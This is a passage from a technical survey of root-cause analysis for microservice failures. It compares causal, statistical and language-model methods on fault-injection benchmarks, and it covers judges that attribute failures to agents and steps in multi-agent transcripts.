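In the incident, the marker might move from A or C to B with probability 0.9 and otherwise stay where it is. From B, it might stay with probability 0.8 and move to A or C with probability 0.1 each. Over a long walk, it would then spend 82% of its steps at B and 9% at each of A and C. PageRank adds occasional jumps to a random metric.

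The walk finds B here, but it does not test whether B's own behaviour has changed. If C had been slow instead, B would still have correlated strongly with A and could have collected many visits. Li and colleagues also complain that such scores are hard to explain to the people who have to act on them.

A simpler rule is to start at the failing metric and follow abnormal metrics back towards their causes, stopping when no further cause is abnormal. In the example, the search goes from A to B and stops, because C is normal. The result depends heavily on where engineers set the threshold for "abnormal". In one Oracle failure, database administrators traced the problem to sessions waiting for the database to write its log to disk. The search should have stopped at the number of those waits, but it continued to the number of commands executed per second, which was only slightly unusual.

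### A fault as a changed mechanism

In causal inference, an intervention is a deliberate change to one variable, after which a researcher observes what follows. Li and colleagues treat a fault as an intervention that nobody intended. The task is then to find the variable that it changed. Their criterion uses each variable's parents, the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. A variable V is a root cause if, and only if,

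P(V | parents of V) during the incident ≠ P(V | parents of V) in normal operation

This means V no longer behaves as it usually does given its parents' values. B meets this condition because it now takes 280 milliseconds instead of 80, although C still takes 50. A does not, because it still takes 20 milliseconds longer than B.

CIRCA applies the criterion in four steps:

1. It builds the graph from the rules about traffic, response times, errors and resource use.
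2. For each metric, it fits a regression that predicts the metric from its parents, using data from before the incident. By default it collects about two hours of readings, one per minute, and treats the last ten minutes as the incident.
3. It measures how far each reading in the incident is from the prediction. The score is |observed − predicted − μ| ÷ σ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the earlier prediction errors. Each metric keeps its highest score.
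4. It adjusts the scores to favour causes over effects.

Suppose C, *b* and *a* each have a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. The third step then gives these scores, next to those from simply comparing each service with its own average:

| Service | Compared with its own average | Compared with the prediction from its parents |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0 |
| B | 28 | 40 |
| A | 23 | 0 |

As a rule of thumb, anything above 3 is abnormal. The simple comparison ranks B first, with A nearly as suspicious, but in the regression A doesn't look suspicious at all.

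It can do so only if it predicts well in conditions absent from its training data. Before the incident, B took about 80 milliseconds, so the regression for A has to extrapolate to 280. If A times out after 250 milliseconds and retries, the prediction will be wrong and A will look faulty. Li and colleagues encountered this problem in the Oracle data, where the number of log waits during one failure exceeded all earlier readings.

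The fourth step is meant to compensate. If a metric scores at least 3, CIRCA adds the highest score among the metrics it directly influences, replacing any that score below 3 with the metrics they influence in turn. In the failure with the log waits, the number of waits scored 1,638.8, but the average time of a log write, which it influences in the graph, scored 5,389.8. The adjustment raised the score for the number of waits to 7,028.6 and put that metric first. Li and colleagues say that this step still needs checking on more real data.

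### Searching in chunks

Ikram and colleagues also look for the changed mechanism, but their method, RCD, needs no call graph. It combines the normal and faulty data and adds one variable, F, which is 0 in normal operation and 1 during the incident. F represents the fault, and the root cause is whatever F influences directly.

RCD uses the same test as PC. A's response time depends on F, since A is slow whenever F is 1. But among moments when B's response time is the same, A's response time no longer depends on F, so RCD removes the link between F and A. No such comparison removes the link between F and B.

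To save time, RCD splits the metrics at random into small chunks, usually of five, and tests each chunk separately. With chunks of two, the three services and an unaffected service D might go through these rounds:

1. In the chunk with A and C, C is normal and drops out. A stays, because C can't account for its delay.
2. In the chunk with B and D, D drops out and B stays.
3. RCD puts the survivors, A and B, into one chunk. B now accounts for A's delay, so A drops out.

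RCD also skips every test that doesn't involve F, because it doesn't need the arrows among the other metrics. On simulated data with 500 metrics, it took about 22 seconds, while a version that learned the whole graph took more than two and a half hours.

Ikram and colleagues prove that RCD finds the true root causes if its tests are always correct and no hidden variable influences two of the metrics. In practice the tests are sometimes wrong, especially when data are scarce. They also need the values from before and during the incident to overlap. If B never took more than 100 milliseconds before the incident and never less than 250 during it, there are no normal moments when B was similarly slow to compare A against.

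*Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery* (Lee, Zhou and Kocaoglu, 2026) proposes learning as much of the graph as possible before anything fails. The method accepts a partial graph, so it can start from one like those PC produces, where the directions of some arrows are undecided.

### What would have prevented the delay?

In the three-service example, we asked what A's response time would have been if B's own work had taken its usual time. Questions about what would have happened if one thing had been different are called counterfactuals. *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) turns them into a general method. It writes each variable as a function of its parents and a noise term, which stands for everything the parents don't explain. In the example, *b* and *a* are the noise terms.

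The method calculates each noise term from the observed values, replaces one or more of the noise terms with typical values, and recalculates the result. Replacing *a* = 20 with another typical value leaves A at about 300 milliseconds. Replacing *b* = 230 with a typical value brings A back to about 100 milliseconds.

With two faults, the order of replacement can matter. Suppose *a* and *b* both rose by 200 milliseconds, so A took 500, and engineers count anything over 250 as a failure. Restoring either one alone leaves A at 300, which is still a failure, so whichever is restored second appears to solve the problem. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a reward among players. The method averages each term's contribution over every possible order, so *a* and *b* would each get half the blame.

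The actual measure scores an outcome as −log P, where P is the probability of a result at least that extreme, so it is finer than pass or fail. With natural logarithms, a one-in-1,000 result scores 6.9. A failure that needs both a one-in-1,000 fault and a condition that holds half the time scores 7.6, with 6.9 from the fault and 0.7 from the condition. Rare events get most of the blame, which fits the intuition that a common event can't by itself explain a rare one.

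Budhathoki and colleagues illustrate the result with an imaginary shopping website. One customer waits unusually long, and all four services behind the page are slow. The method attributes 58% of the delay's score to the web service itself, 40% to the database and 1% to each of the other two, which are mostly waiting for the database.

A noise term can hide whether a change is in a service or in its connection to another service. If A began calling B twice per request, A's response time would rise from 100 to 180 milliseconds, and subtraction would give *a* = 100. That correctly points to A, but doesn't show that the change is in its connection to B. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) describes a method that can identify connections as well as services as root causes.

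Sage also uses counterfactuals, but it changes metrics that engineers can measure and control, such as processor load. Gan and colleagues train small neural networks, one per service, to predict response times from these metrics, and connect them according to the causal graph. When the application becomes too slow, Sage resets one service's metrics to their normal values in the model and predicts the new total response time. If the total falls below the target, Sage treats that service as the cause. It then repeats the process for each of the service's resources, and can respond by giving the service more processor time or starting extra copies. If resetting a single service is never enough, Sage tries combinations.

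A causal model helps when a service is busy only because another service is faulty. In some applications, a service becomes busier while it waits for a slow callee, so if service A calls a slow service B, both might show a high processor load. Resetting A's load in the model would leave the total too high, while resetting B's would fix it. Engineers can run the same experiment on the live application by restoring an earlier version or configuration, but each attempt takes time, and a wrong guess may make things worse.

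Researchers disagree about whether root-cause analysis needs counterfactuals. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the changed variable can be found without them. Budhathoki and colleagues say counterfactuals seem unavoidable for explaining a single event. The two groups are partly answering different questions, since Li and colleagues use CIRCA to find the mechanism that changed, while Budhathoki and colleagues calculate how much each service contributed to a particular delay.

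Counterfactuals are harder to estimate from data. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, point out that the method needs a full causal model and relies on regressions in regions with few observations. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) reports that the error of counterfactual methods grows with the distance between normal and abnormal data. It proposes testing the true root cause only with predictions in the normal range. In the example, this would mean setting B to 80 milliseconds and predicting A from that value, which the earlier data can support. Sage has a similar limit. According to Gan and colleagues, it can't diagnose a situation unlike any in its training data.

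### Putting a vendor agent in the graph

If the complaint is about delay, a vendor agent can take the place of C. The manufacturer knows how long X's agent took and can subtract that to find B's own time. The main difficulty is variation in the agent's time. If the agent normally takes 40 seconds with a standard deviation of 30, an extra minute scores only 2 on CIRCA's scale and looks normal.

The wrong seal is a harder case, because the fault is in the text of an answer. The subtraction in the three-service example relied on four assumptions:

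1. Engineers know each variable's parents.
2. No hidden variable influences two of the measured ones.
3. The variables are numbers, and the rules connecting them stay the same during the incident.
4. Engineers can recover the noise from what they observe.

Reversing the call graph gives the wrong parents here. The arrows would run from X and Y to the assistant, which waits for both, but a wrong part number passes from X's answer through the assistant to Y's order. If the manufacturer saved the messages, it can draw that path from its own records: the employee's request influences the question to X, which influences X's answer, which influences the order.

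X's answer also has hidden parents, such as the catalogue and the language model, and X need not document them the way Oracle documents its databases. The manufacturer can still put them all into X's noise term. The analysis might then show that X's answers to the same kind of question had changed, but not why.

Ikram and colleagues describe an outage in which a service returned errors for three and a half hours, although its engineers could find nothing wrong with it. The cause was a bad update to an Amazon component that the service used and the company did not monitor. RCD named the service's own disk space, error rate and memory. This led engineers close to the fault, but RCD could not name the component itself because the data contained no metrics from it. With records only from the assistant, a similar analysis might well name the assistant when X was wrong. Recording X's answer as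 a separate variable reduces this risk.

X's agent may also ask the assistant something before it answers, so each influences the other and the causal graph contains a loop. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) shows that its method can narrow the candidates in such a loop only to a shortlist containing the root cause and any of its parents in the same loop. The manufacturer can avoid the loop by treating each message as a separate variable, since a later message can't influence an earlier one.

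Hidden common causes are likely among vendors. X and Y might use the same company's language model or the same parts catalogue, and a bad update could cause errors in both in the same week. A discovery algorithm could then draw an arrow from X to Y that doesn't exist. Ikram and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in another of their outages, in which RCD ranked a healthy cache first. FCI allows for such hidden variables, but the manufacturer would not learn from it which catalogue the two vendors shared.

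Budhathoki and colleagues could tolerate a hidden cause in one of their tests because they already knew the mechanism. They studied floods at a measuring station in England just below where three rivers join. The hidden cause was rain, which affects all the rivers and would have distorted a regression. But nearly all the water that passes the upstream stations also passes the one below, so they could subtract the upstream flows and treat the remainder as noise. The manufacturer has no comparable rule for how a question leads to a part number.

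The third assumption fails in a more basic way. If the right part is PS-4471 and X returns PS-4417, the difference of 54 means nothing. A regression can't use such values, but RCD works with categories. The manufacturer could therefore record whether each question was complete and whether each part number was right. Suppose it checks 50 complete questions from before X's latest update and 50 from after, and finds one wrong answer in the first group and ten in the second. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time, so this is good evidence that X's mechanism changed.

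That approach needs a batch of checked answers, but the manufacturer may have only one wrong seal. Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025), in a later version of the paper by Okati and colleagues, call the need for many samples a severe limitation of most methods even in ordinary systems, where engineers often have only one or a few samples from after a failure.

The way a disturbance spreads may also change during the incident, whereas Schkoda and Janzing require it to follow the same equations as in normal operation. An assistant that receives an odd part number might ask again, search elsewhere or stop instead of passing it on, and its next step may depend on how the answer is worded. Gan and colleagues retrain the affected parts of Sage's model whenever a service changes, but if X replaces its agent's language model without announcing it, the manufacturer won't know that its older data no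 longer apply.

Recovering the noise is the hardest of the four. Suppose again that the assistant left out the pump's serial number and X returned the wrong part. The manufacturer wants to know whether X would have answered correctly if the question had been complete. Budhathoki and colleagues describe noise as a switch that selects one function from inputs to outputs. With two possible questions (with or without the serial number) and two possible answers (right or wrong), there are four such functions. The wrong answer to the incomplete question rules out two of them. Under one of the others, X's agent is wrong either way, perhaps because it is using an old catalogue. Under the other, it is right whenever it has the serial number.

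The first would make X responsible and the second the assistant, but both fit the manufacturer's record equally well. With response times, one subtraction is enough to tell such cases apart. Here somebody would have to send X the complete question and check its answer, and even then X might answer differently for reasons unrelated to the serial number.

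## How accurately these methods find faults in microservices

Researchers can measure a localization method's accuracy only if they know the true cause of each failure. Real incidents seldom have an undisputed cause, so in most studies researchers use fault injection. They deliberately cause a fault in one service of a test application, record what happens and check whether the method identifies that service.

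Pham and colleagues ran the comparison that set the question for later work. They installed three open-source applications: Online Boutique (12 services), Sock Shop (15) and Train Ticket (64). Software simulated 100 to 200 people using each application at once. The researchers then caused 125 failures per application, each time introducing one of five faults (an overloaded processor, a memory leak, heavy disk use, a network delay or lost packets) into one of five services.

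A localization method returns a ranked list of suspects. AC@k is the share of failures for which the true cause is among the first k suspects, and Avg@5 is the average of AC@1 to AC@5. For a single failure with one cause, the scores are:

| Rank of the true cause | AC@1 | AC@3 | AC@5 | Avg@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
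| 6 or lower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A method that always ranked the true cause second would therefore have an Avg@5 of 0.8 without ever being right in first place.

The scores also depend on how many services a method has to rank. If a program ranks *N* services at random, AC@k is *k*/*N* and Avg@5 is 3/*N* on average. Online Boutique has 12 services, which gives an Avg@5 of 0.25, and Pham and colleagues' random baseline scored about that. On Train Ticket, the baseline scored about 0.07. A method that scores 0.25 is therefore no better than chance on Online Boutique, but would be a modest success on Train Ticket.

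### Twenty-one methods against a random guess

Pham and colleagues first tested nine causal discovery methods on simulated data with known graphs. They scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of inferred arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method found. A perfect score is 1. The best F1 was 0.54 for graphs of about ten variables and 0.38 for graphs of 50, and Train Ticket is larger than either, with 212 metrics.

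They then tested 21 localization methods. Most of those that inferred a graph from the metrics and searched it with a random walk or PageRank did about as well as chance. These are some of the Avg@5 scores for processor faults on Train Ticket:

| Method | Given the exact failure time | Given a time one minute late |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.07 | not used |
| PC graph with PageRank | 0.07 | not used |
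| PC graph with random walk | 0.16 | not used |
| RCD | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| CausalRCA | 0.53 | not used |
| CIRCA | 0.66 | 0 |
| NSigma | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| BARO | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The two methods at the bottom use no causal graph. RCD, which looks for changed mechanisms in small groups of metrics, needs more data than most methods. On Online Boutique, its score rose from 0.13 with one minute of readings to 0.79 with ten minutes.

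Pham and colleagues tested CIRCA with a graph inferred by the PC algorithm because they had no real call graph to give it. Their study is good evidence against graphs inferred from metrics alone, at least in large applications, but it does not test graphs drawn from traces.

### BARO and the missing minute

NSigma measures how many standard deviations each metric's readings after the failure are from its average before. BARO does nearly the same, but uses the median and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the readings. Both rank metrics by their largest deviation.

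This small change explains why BARO tolerates a late alarm. Suppose a service's processor use averages 20% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and jumps to 90% when the fault begins. A monitor takes one reading per second, and the method has ten minutes of normal readings. If the alarm comes a minute late, 60 readings of about 90% end up among the "normal" ones:

| | Exact time | One minute late |
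|---|---|---|
| Average of the "normal" readings | 20 | 26.4 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 20.2 |
| NSigma's score for a reading of 90 | 35 | 3.1 |
| Median | 20 | 20.3 |
| Interquartile range | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| BARO's score for a reading of 90 | 26 | 23 |

A healthy metric reaches 3.1 standard deviations by chance about once in 1,000 readings, so with 212 metrics, several healthy ones will probably outrank the faulty one. BARO's score hardly changes, because a minority of extreme readings barely moves a median.

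BARO also estimates when the failure began. It uses change-point detection, which looks for the moment when several metrics together start to follow a different pattern. Pham, one of BARO's developers, argues that most methods assume the failure was detected correctly and may fail when an alarm is late or noisy. BARO needed about 0.01 seconds per failure on Train Ticket, while CIRCA with its inferred graph needed more than an hour.

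BARO's scoring doesn't depend on which service calls which, so it can work only if the damaged service's own metrics usually change the most. If they do, an even cruder rule might be enough.

### Counting alerts

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a simple rule called SimpleRCA in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*. It raises an alert when a metric exceeds its usual range, when a service's slow requests take several times as long as normal, or when words such as "ERROR" suddenly become common in a service's logs. It then selects the service with the most alerts as the suspected root cause.

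Much of Fang and colleagues' test data came from *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of 735 injected failures in Pham's three applications, released with 15 methods for comparison. On the parts of RCAEval that include logs or traces as well as metrics, SimpleRCA ranked the right service first in 58% of cases on average and BARO in 24%. On other collections, SimpleRCA did about as well as more elaborate methods, or somewhat worse. The gap was largest on a collection called Eadro, where a trained model scored 97% to 99% and SimpleRCA 81% to 83%. Fang and colleagues attribute this gap to overlap between the model's training and test data.

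Where symptoms appear helps explain why counting works. Of 737 failures in the existing collections, 68% produced pronounced symptoms only in the damaged service, and 18% produced no pronounced symptoms in any service. Only 14% produced stronger symptoms in another service than in the damaged one, and researchers developed causal graphs for these cases.

Fang and colleagues then built a harder test from a version of Train Ticket with 50 services. They injected 9,152 faults of 31 types and kept only the 1,430 that measurably worsened the success rate or response time of users' requests. Of the other 84.4%, some were too weak to have a measurable effect, and others damaged code that no simulated user ran.

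On these, 11 published methods ranked the right service first in 21% of cases on average. The best were MicroRCA at 37% and BARO at 36%, while MicroRank, which combines PageRank with a comparison of normal and failed traces, reached only 4%. SimpleRCA, which counts alerts, fell to 28%, but it ranked the right service among its top five in 80% of cases, more than any other method.

### Leads that reverse

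A company choosing a method needs to know whether the one that did best in a published comparison would also do best on its own system. Hu and colleagues tested this on 11 subsystems (applications or traffic scenarios) from three public benchmarks, RCAEval, PetShop and OpenRCA. They compared 16 methods: ten published methods, three simple rules of their own and three baselines that come with one of the benchmarks. PetShop has 68 failures of a single application under four patterns of traffic. OpenRCA has 335 failures from a bank, a telecom company and an online market, and methods may have to identify the faulty component, the reason for the failure and its time to within a minute.

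For each pair of methods, they compared the average lead with its spread, the standard deviation of the lead across subsystems. Two pairs from RCAEval show the difference:

| First-place lead | Online Boutique | Sock Shop | Train Ticket | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARO over CIRCA | +0.064 | +0.144 | +0.232 | 0.147 | 0.084 |
| RCD over CausalRCA | −0.075 | +0.213 | −0.048 | 0.030 | 0.159 |

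RCD's average lead comes entirely from Sock Shop. Among published methods, 14 of the 15 leads that were larger than their spread held on every subsystem, while six of the eight that were smaller than their spread reversed on at least one.

This pattern is partly arithmetic, because with three systems a lead can reverse on one of them only if the spread is more than about 87% of the average lead. Comparing the lead with the spread is therefore a good way to check a claim that one method beats another on every system tested, but it predicts poorly which will do better on a new one. Hu and colleagues held out one subsystem at a time and used the others to choose between neighbouring methods. Four of the 19 choices with a lead above the spread were wrong, as were four of the 17 others.

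BARO's lead over CIRCA passed the check but reversed on a second set of failures from the same applications. On Online Boutique, the share of failures in which BARO ranked the true cause first fell from 74% to 14%, which was 52 percentage points below CIRCA. The second set includes disk activity, which the first did not record, and BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in 77 of 90 failures, regardless of the actual fault. The true cause was still among its top three candidates in 88% of cases.

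The choice of input file mattered nearly as much. RCAEval supplies the first set of Train Ticket data both as a raw table with well over 1,000 columns and as a reduced one with about 200. BARO's Avg@5 was 0.779 with the reduced table, close to what its developers had published, but 0.261 with the raw one. The released software read the raw table, although the documentation matched the reduced one. CIRCA beat RCD on the reduced tables but lost to it on the raw ones.

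Evaluation software can also fail without raising an error. CausalRCA stopped working with a newer version of a library it depends on, and returned the metrics in the order they appeared in the input file. Hu and colleagues found this in all 30 cases they tried, and anyone who scored that output would have taken it for a genuine ranking.

A simple baseline also did well on PetShop. It ranks services by correlation and was right in 64% of cases, compared with 45% for CIRCA, the best published method. The six methods tested on OpenRCA all did poorly, scoring no higher than 0.25 on any of its four subsystems, even with credit for partly correct answers.

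*Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) compares a new method that uses no graph with CIRCA, a causal method and the strongest of the existing methods it tested on RCAEval's 735 failures. The new method did better overall, ranking the cause first in 157 cases where CIRCA did not, but CIRCA did so in 55 cases where the new method did not.

### Language models as diagnosticians

The highest recent scores come from language models that examine the data themselves. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, took 90 failures from eight public collections, including RCAEval and OpenRCA. They gave each method the period of the failure, the list of possible culprits and the recorded data. The scores for language models are averages over two or three mid-tier models:

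| Approach | Right in first place |
|---|---|
| Codex, a coding agent that writes its own analysis programs | 77% |
| An agent that sends its own queries to the data | 73% |
| A single call to a model with a prepared summary | 65% |
| Five published diagnostic agents | 16% to 53% |
| NSigma | 39% |
| SimpleRCA | 33% |
| BARO | 22% |
| CIRCA | 18% |
| RCD | 6% |
| Random choice | 5.5% |

The best single run, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, was right in 88.9% of cases. It took under five minutes and cost about 26 cents per failure. Cheaper models were less consistent. Three identical runs of Codex with one such model scored 62%, 69% and 76%.

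In one failure, the models benefited from choosing their own evidence. A configuration fault in a shop application stopped the cart service's calls from reaching the inventory service. Inventory's traffic fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, so it raised no errors. NSigma and BARO give high scores only to metrics that rise, so they ranked this traffic metric second to last of 373. One of the published agents followed the chain of failing calls and stopped at cart. The simple approaches correctly named inventory after finding the line "Connection refused (inventory:9090)" in cart's log, where it appeared 43 times before the fault and 609 times during it.

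The evidence was a sentence in the caller's log, which the model could read. This is encouraging for chains of agents, where most of the evidence is text. But the log sentence named both the error and the service involved, which the answer from X's agent in the purchasing case did not.

Bi and colleagues' figures apply only to failures that left detectable evidence in the data. They screened 542 cases and excluded 56 in which neither a language model nor an automatic check could find any sign of the fault. Excluding these cases is sensible for comparing methods, but it removes the hardest ones and may favour those that a language model can solve. The failures are also public, so some of the models may have been trained on them. The researchers told Codex not to try to identify the source of the data.

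Knowledge of the particular system also helps. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, an older model, on one of OpenRCA's two online-market deployments. A case counted as solved only if GPT-5.2 got everything asked about the failure right. The model solved 11 of 78 cases at first, and 28 when it was also given rules about how each type of fault shows up in the data. Those rules came from past failures with known causes in the other deployment, which has the same structure. Rules that a model wrote from only the names of the faults and metrics raised the number from 11 to just 15.

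Naming the correct root cause does not prove that the reasoning behind it was correct. In *OpenRCA 2.0* (2026), Fang, Yang and colleagues argue that labelling only the root cause reduces the task largely to pattern matching. Their 500 cases also include labels for the path by which each fault spread to the visible symptoms. In *STAR*, Wang, Liao and Wu (2026) describe how a diagnostic agent's small early mistake, such as choosing too narrow a time window, can carry through every later step and lead to a wrong diagnosis.

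### Injected faults and real ones

There is much less evidence from production systems. *Bridging the Delay* describes LagRCA, a causal method that Alibaba uses on its live services. In experiments, LagRCA ranked the true cause among its top five candidates in 88.3% of cases, 21.8 percentage points more than the best alternative. For the live system, the paper reports faster diagnosis and less manual work, which are hard to compare with an accuracy score.

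Collections that researchers call "real-world" may contain staged faults. Bi and colleagues report that the faults in all eight of their sources, including OpenRCA, came from injection tools, competition organisers or drills. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) calls OpenRCA's 335 cases "real-world", and the bank, telecom and market systems are more realistic than a demonstration shop.

Staged faults differ from ordinary incidents in several ways that make them easier to diagnose:

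- The researchers know the cause because they created it, whereas engineers have to agree on one after a real incident.
- They know the starting time to the second, which for NSigma and CIRCA can make the difference between a good score and almost none.
- They usually inject one fault at a time into a system that was healthy just before. Bi and colleagues excluded 69 cases because the period before the fault was not clean.
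- They can produce as many failures as they need. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* also uses data from a company's live systems, where engineers had confirmed only 88 anomalies among 773,340 data points, or about one in 8,800.

Finding faults may be easier in production in one respect, because a large company may record more data than existing collections of cases contain. Fang and colleagues found that 99% of the cases in those collections lacked at least one type of data relevant to the fault. But a company's data may also have gaps, as Meta's traces do.

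### The faults that leave a number behind

Accuracy varies as much by type of fault as by method. Fang and colleagues measure accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the true cause always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. One method, BARO, scored 0.95 when a Java program ran short of memory and 0.87 when a service's container was killed. When the network corrupted data, no method scored above 0.40. Nearly every method failed completely when a service's clock was wrong or its network addresses were scrambled.

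These results fit what made BARO and SimpleRCA work. The methods do well when a fault causes a large change in a metric that the monitoring system records, either in the faulty service or in one right beside it. Bi and colleagues found the same with NSigma, which was right more often when the fault was in a single running copy of a service (55%) than in the service as a whole (34%), because overloading a copy changes that copy's own metrics.

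Fang and colleagues made functions inside Train Ticket return wrong values, a fault that resembles the wrong seal. Accuracy fell sharply on these faults, even though the test included only those that had visibly slowed users' requests or made them fail. A function that promptly returned the wrong part number with a success code would have done neither, so the researchers' filter would have classed it as "No Anomaly" and dropped it before any method could diagnose it.

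## Finding the agent and step at fault by reading a transcript

If X's agent returns PS-4417 instead of PS-4471, the answer has the usual length and format, arrives in the usual time and comes with a success code, so BARO and SimpleRCA would have nothing unusual to detect. The transcript, the record of what the agents wrote to one another and to their tools, may still contain the evidence, and someone who compares it with the pump's manual can find the mistake.

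Reading transcripts takes time, so researchers use language models to do it. They call the task failure attribution and the model a judge. The judge reads the transcript of a failed run and has to name the agent at fault and the step where it went wrong. A step is usually one turn by one agent.

### Errors in plausible text

Many of the methods for services measure how far a number has moved from its usual value, but text has no such scale. Two correct answers to a question may share hardly any words, and a wrong answer may differ from a right one only in the order of two digits. How unusual an answer looks is therefore weak evidence of whether it is correct.

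It can also be hard to see where an error began. A traditional program throws an exception where it fails, but an agent can carry on after a bad decision whose consequences only show many steps later, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. Some transcripts contain error messages, but these can mislead a judge, as the "file not found" message did in the run about feeding a dragon.

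A judge therefore has to compare what the steps mean. In an example from *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. A web agent retrieved one ranking at step 12. At step 16 another agent compared the two, but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the retrieved table, and included *Wonder Woman 1984*, which was just below it. At step 19 the agents answered five instead of six. A reader can find the mistake only by checking step 16 against the table from step 12.

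### Which step is decisive?

Most researchers look for the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define it with a thought experiment. Take a failed run, replace the action at step *t* with the ideal one, and let the agents continue from there. Let K be the set of all steps for which the run would then succeed. The decisive step is the earliest of them:

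*t*\* = min K

The agent that acted at *t*\* is the one at fault.

Suppose the manufacturer adds a checker, an agent whose job is to compare each part number with the pump's manual before an order goes out. The wrong seal might then arrive like this:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant | Sends X a complete description of the pump |
| 2 | X's agent | Returns PS-4417 instead of PS-4471 |
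| 3 | Checker | Approves PS-4417 |
| 4 | Y's agent | Orders PS-4417 |

A correct answer at step 2 would have brought the right seal, and a rejection at step 3 would have too, provided the assistant then found the right number. K therefore contains steps 2 and 3. The decisive step is 2, so X's agent is at fault.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, meaning that every possible continuation of the run fails. That definition gives a different verdict here, with step 3 as the decisive step and the checker at fault. After step 2 the purchase could still have succeeded, because the checker had not yet looked at the number. Once the checker approved it, nobody else had the job of catching the mistake.

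Taken literally, this definition would often place the fault at an even later step. Y's agent might happen to question the number at step 4, so failure was not strictly inevitable at step 3. Chen and colleagues therefore consider each agent's role. If a later agent is explicitly responsible for catching an error, the run counts as recoverable until that agent misses it.

Each definition suggests a different repair. The manufacturer could ask X to correct its catalogue, or it could rewrite the checker's instructions. But the choice of definition could decide a dispute over who pays for the seal. Under the inevitability definition, the manufacturer would become responsible for many of X's errors just by adding its own checker.

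In some runs, correcting any single step would not be enough. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to find a missing character in a piece of code. A web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinating agent passed them on at step 9, and an assistant invented a solution at step 12. The researchers judged that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but not fully solved the problem. In such cases they choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most, which here was step 12.

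*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, avoids the choice by marking three points in each run: the decisive error, the point where it becomes irreversible, and the first visible sign of failure. In the purchasing case, these could be X's answer, the checker's approval, and somebody opening the box.

### Three ways to help a judge

Judges have improved a good deal since Who&When, the benchmark Ge and colleagues used to test FAMAS, appeared in May 2025. Of its 184 runs, 126 come from teams of agents assembled automatically by software and average about nine steps. The other 58 come from hand-crafted systems and average about 50 steps. In the original study, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. Random choice did about as well on the step in later tests by Ge and colleagues.

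The simplest method is to have a judge read the whole transcript at once. The judge can also read one step at a time and stop at the first serious error, or repeatedly decide which half of the remaining steps contains the error. Newer methods give the judge more help.

Deng and colleagues have their system, DeFA, work out how information moved through the run:

1. DeFA links each step to the later steps that used its content, such as a calculation that used a retrieved value.
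2. It lists the steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspect step got its information, and which later steps adopted, amplified or corrected the result.
4. A language model compares the suspects and chooses the step whose correction would probably have saved the run.

DeFA splits a long run into segments and examines each one in full alongside summaries of the others. The links from the third stage seem to matter a lot, since step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when the final model was given the same suspects without those links.

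DCFA also maps the dependencies between steps, but then asks a model to imagine corrections. The model writes a corrected version of the run and predicts the outcome if only the first *i* steps were corrected. DCFA measures how similar this outcome is to the correct answer, which gives a score S(*i*). The value of correcting step *i* is then

ΔS(*i*) = S(*i*) − S(*i* − 1)

In the purchasing case, S should jump at step 2. But the jump could be small, because DCFA measures similarity of meaning with a text-encoding model, which may treat PS-4417 and PS-4471 as nearly identical. The method also needs the correct answer, which an engineer may not have.

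In AgentLocate, a system by Xia and colleagues, a judge names the agent and step at fault, and three evaluators re-examine the run, each with different instructions. Each evaluator gives its own verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. AgentLocate adds up the confidence behind each verdict and picks the one with the highest total. If two evaluators blame X's answer with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5, and the third blames the checker's approval with 0.9, AgentLocate picks X's answer, by 1.1 to 0.9. It then trains the judge on these discussions, and afterwards the judge works alone.

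### Results in 2026

Newer language models also do much better without any of this help. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic the Who&When transcripts with ordinary instructions. The table shows their best step results next to those of the three systems:

| Method | Model | Who&When runs | Correct answer supplied | Right agent | Right step |
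|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra | Automatically generated | None listed | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Ordinary instructions (Zheng and colleagues) | Opus 4.8 | Hand-crafted | None listed | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| AgentLocate (Xia and colleagues) | Qwen-7B, after training | Automatically generated | No | 69.1% | 38.1% |
| AgentLocate (Xia and colleagues) | Qwen-7B, after training | Hand-crafted | No | 62.5% | 16.7% |
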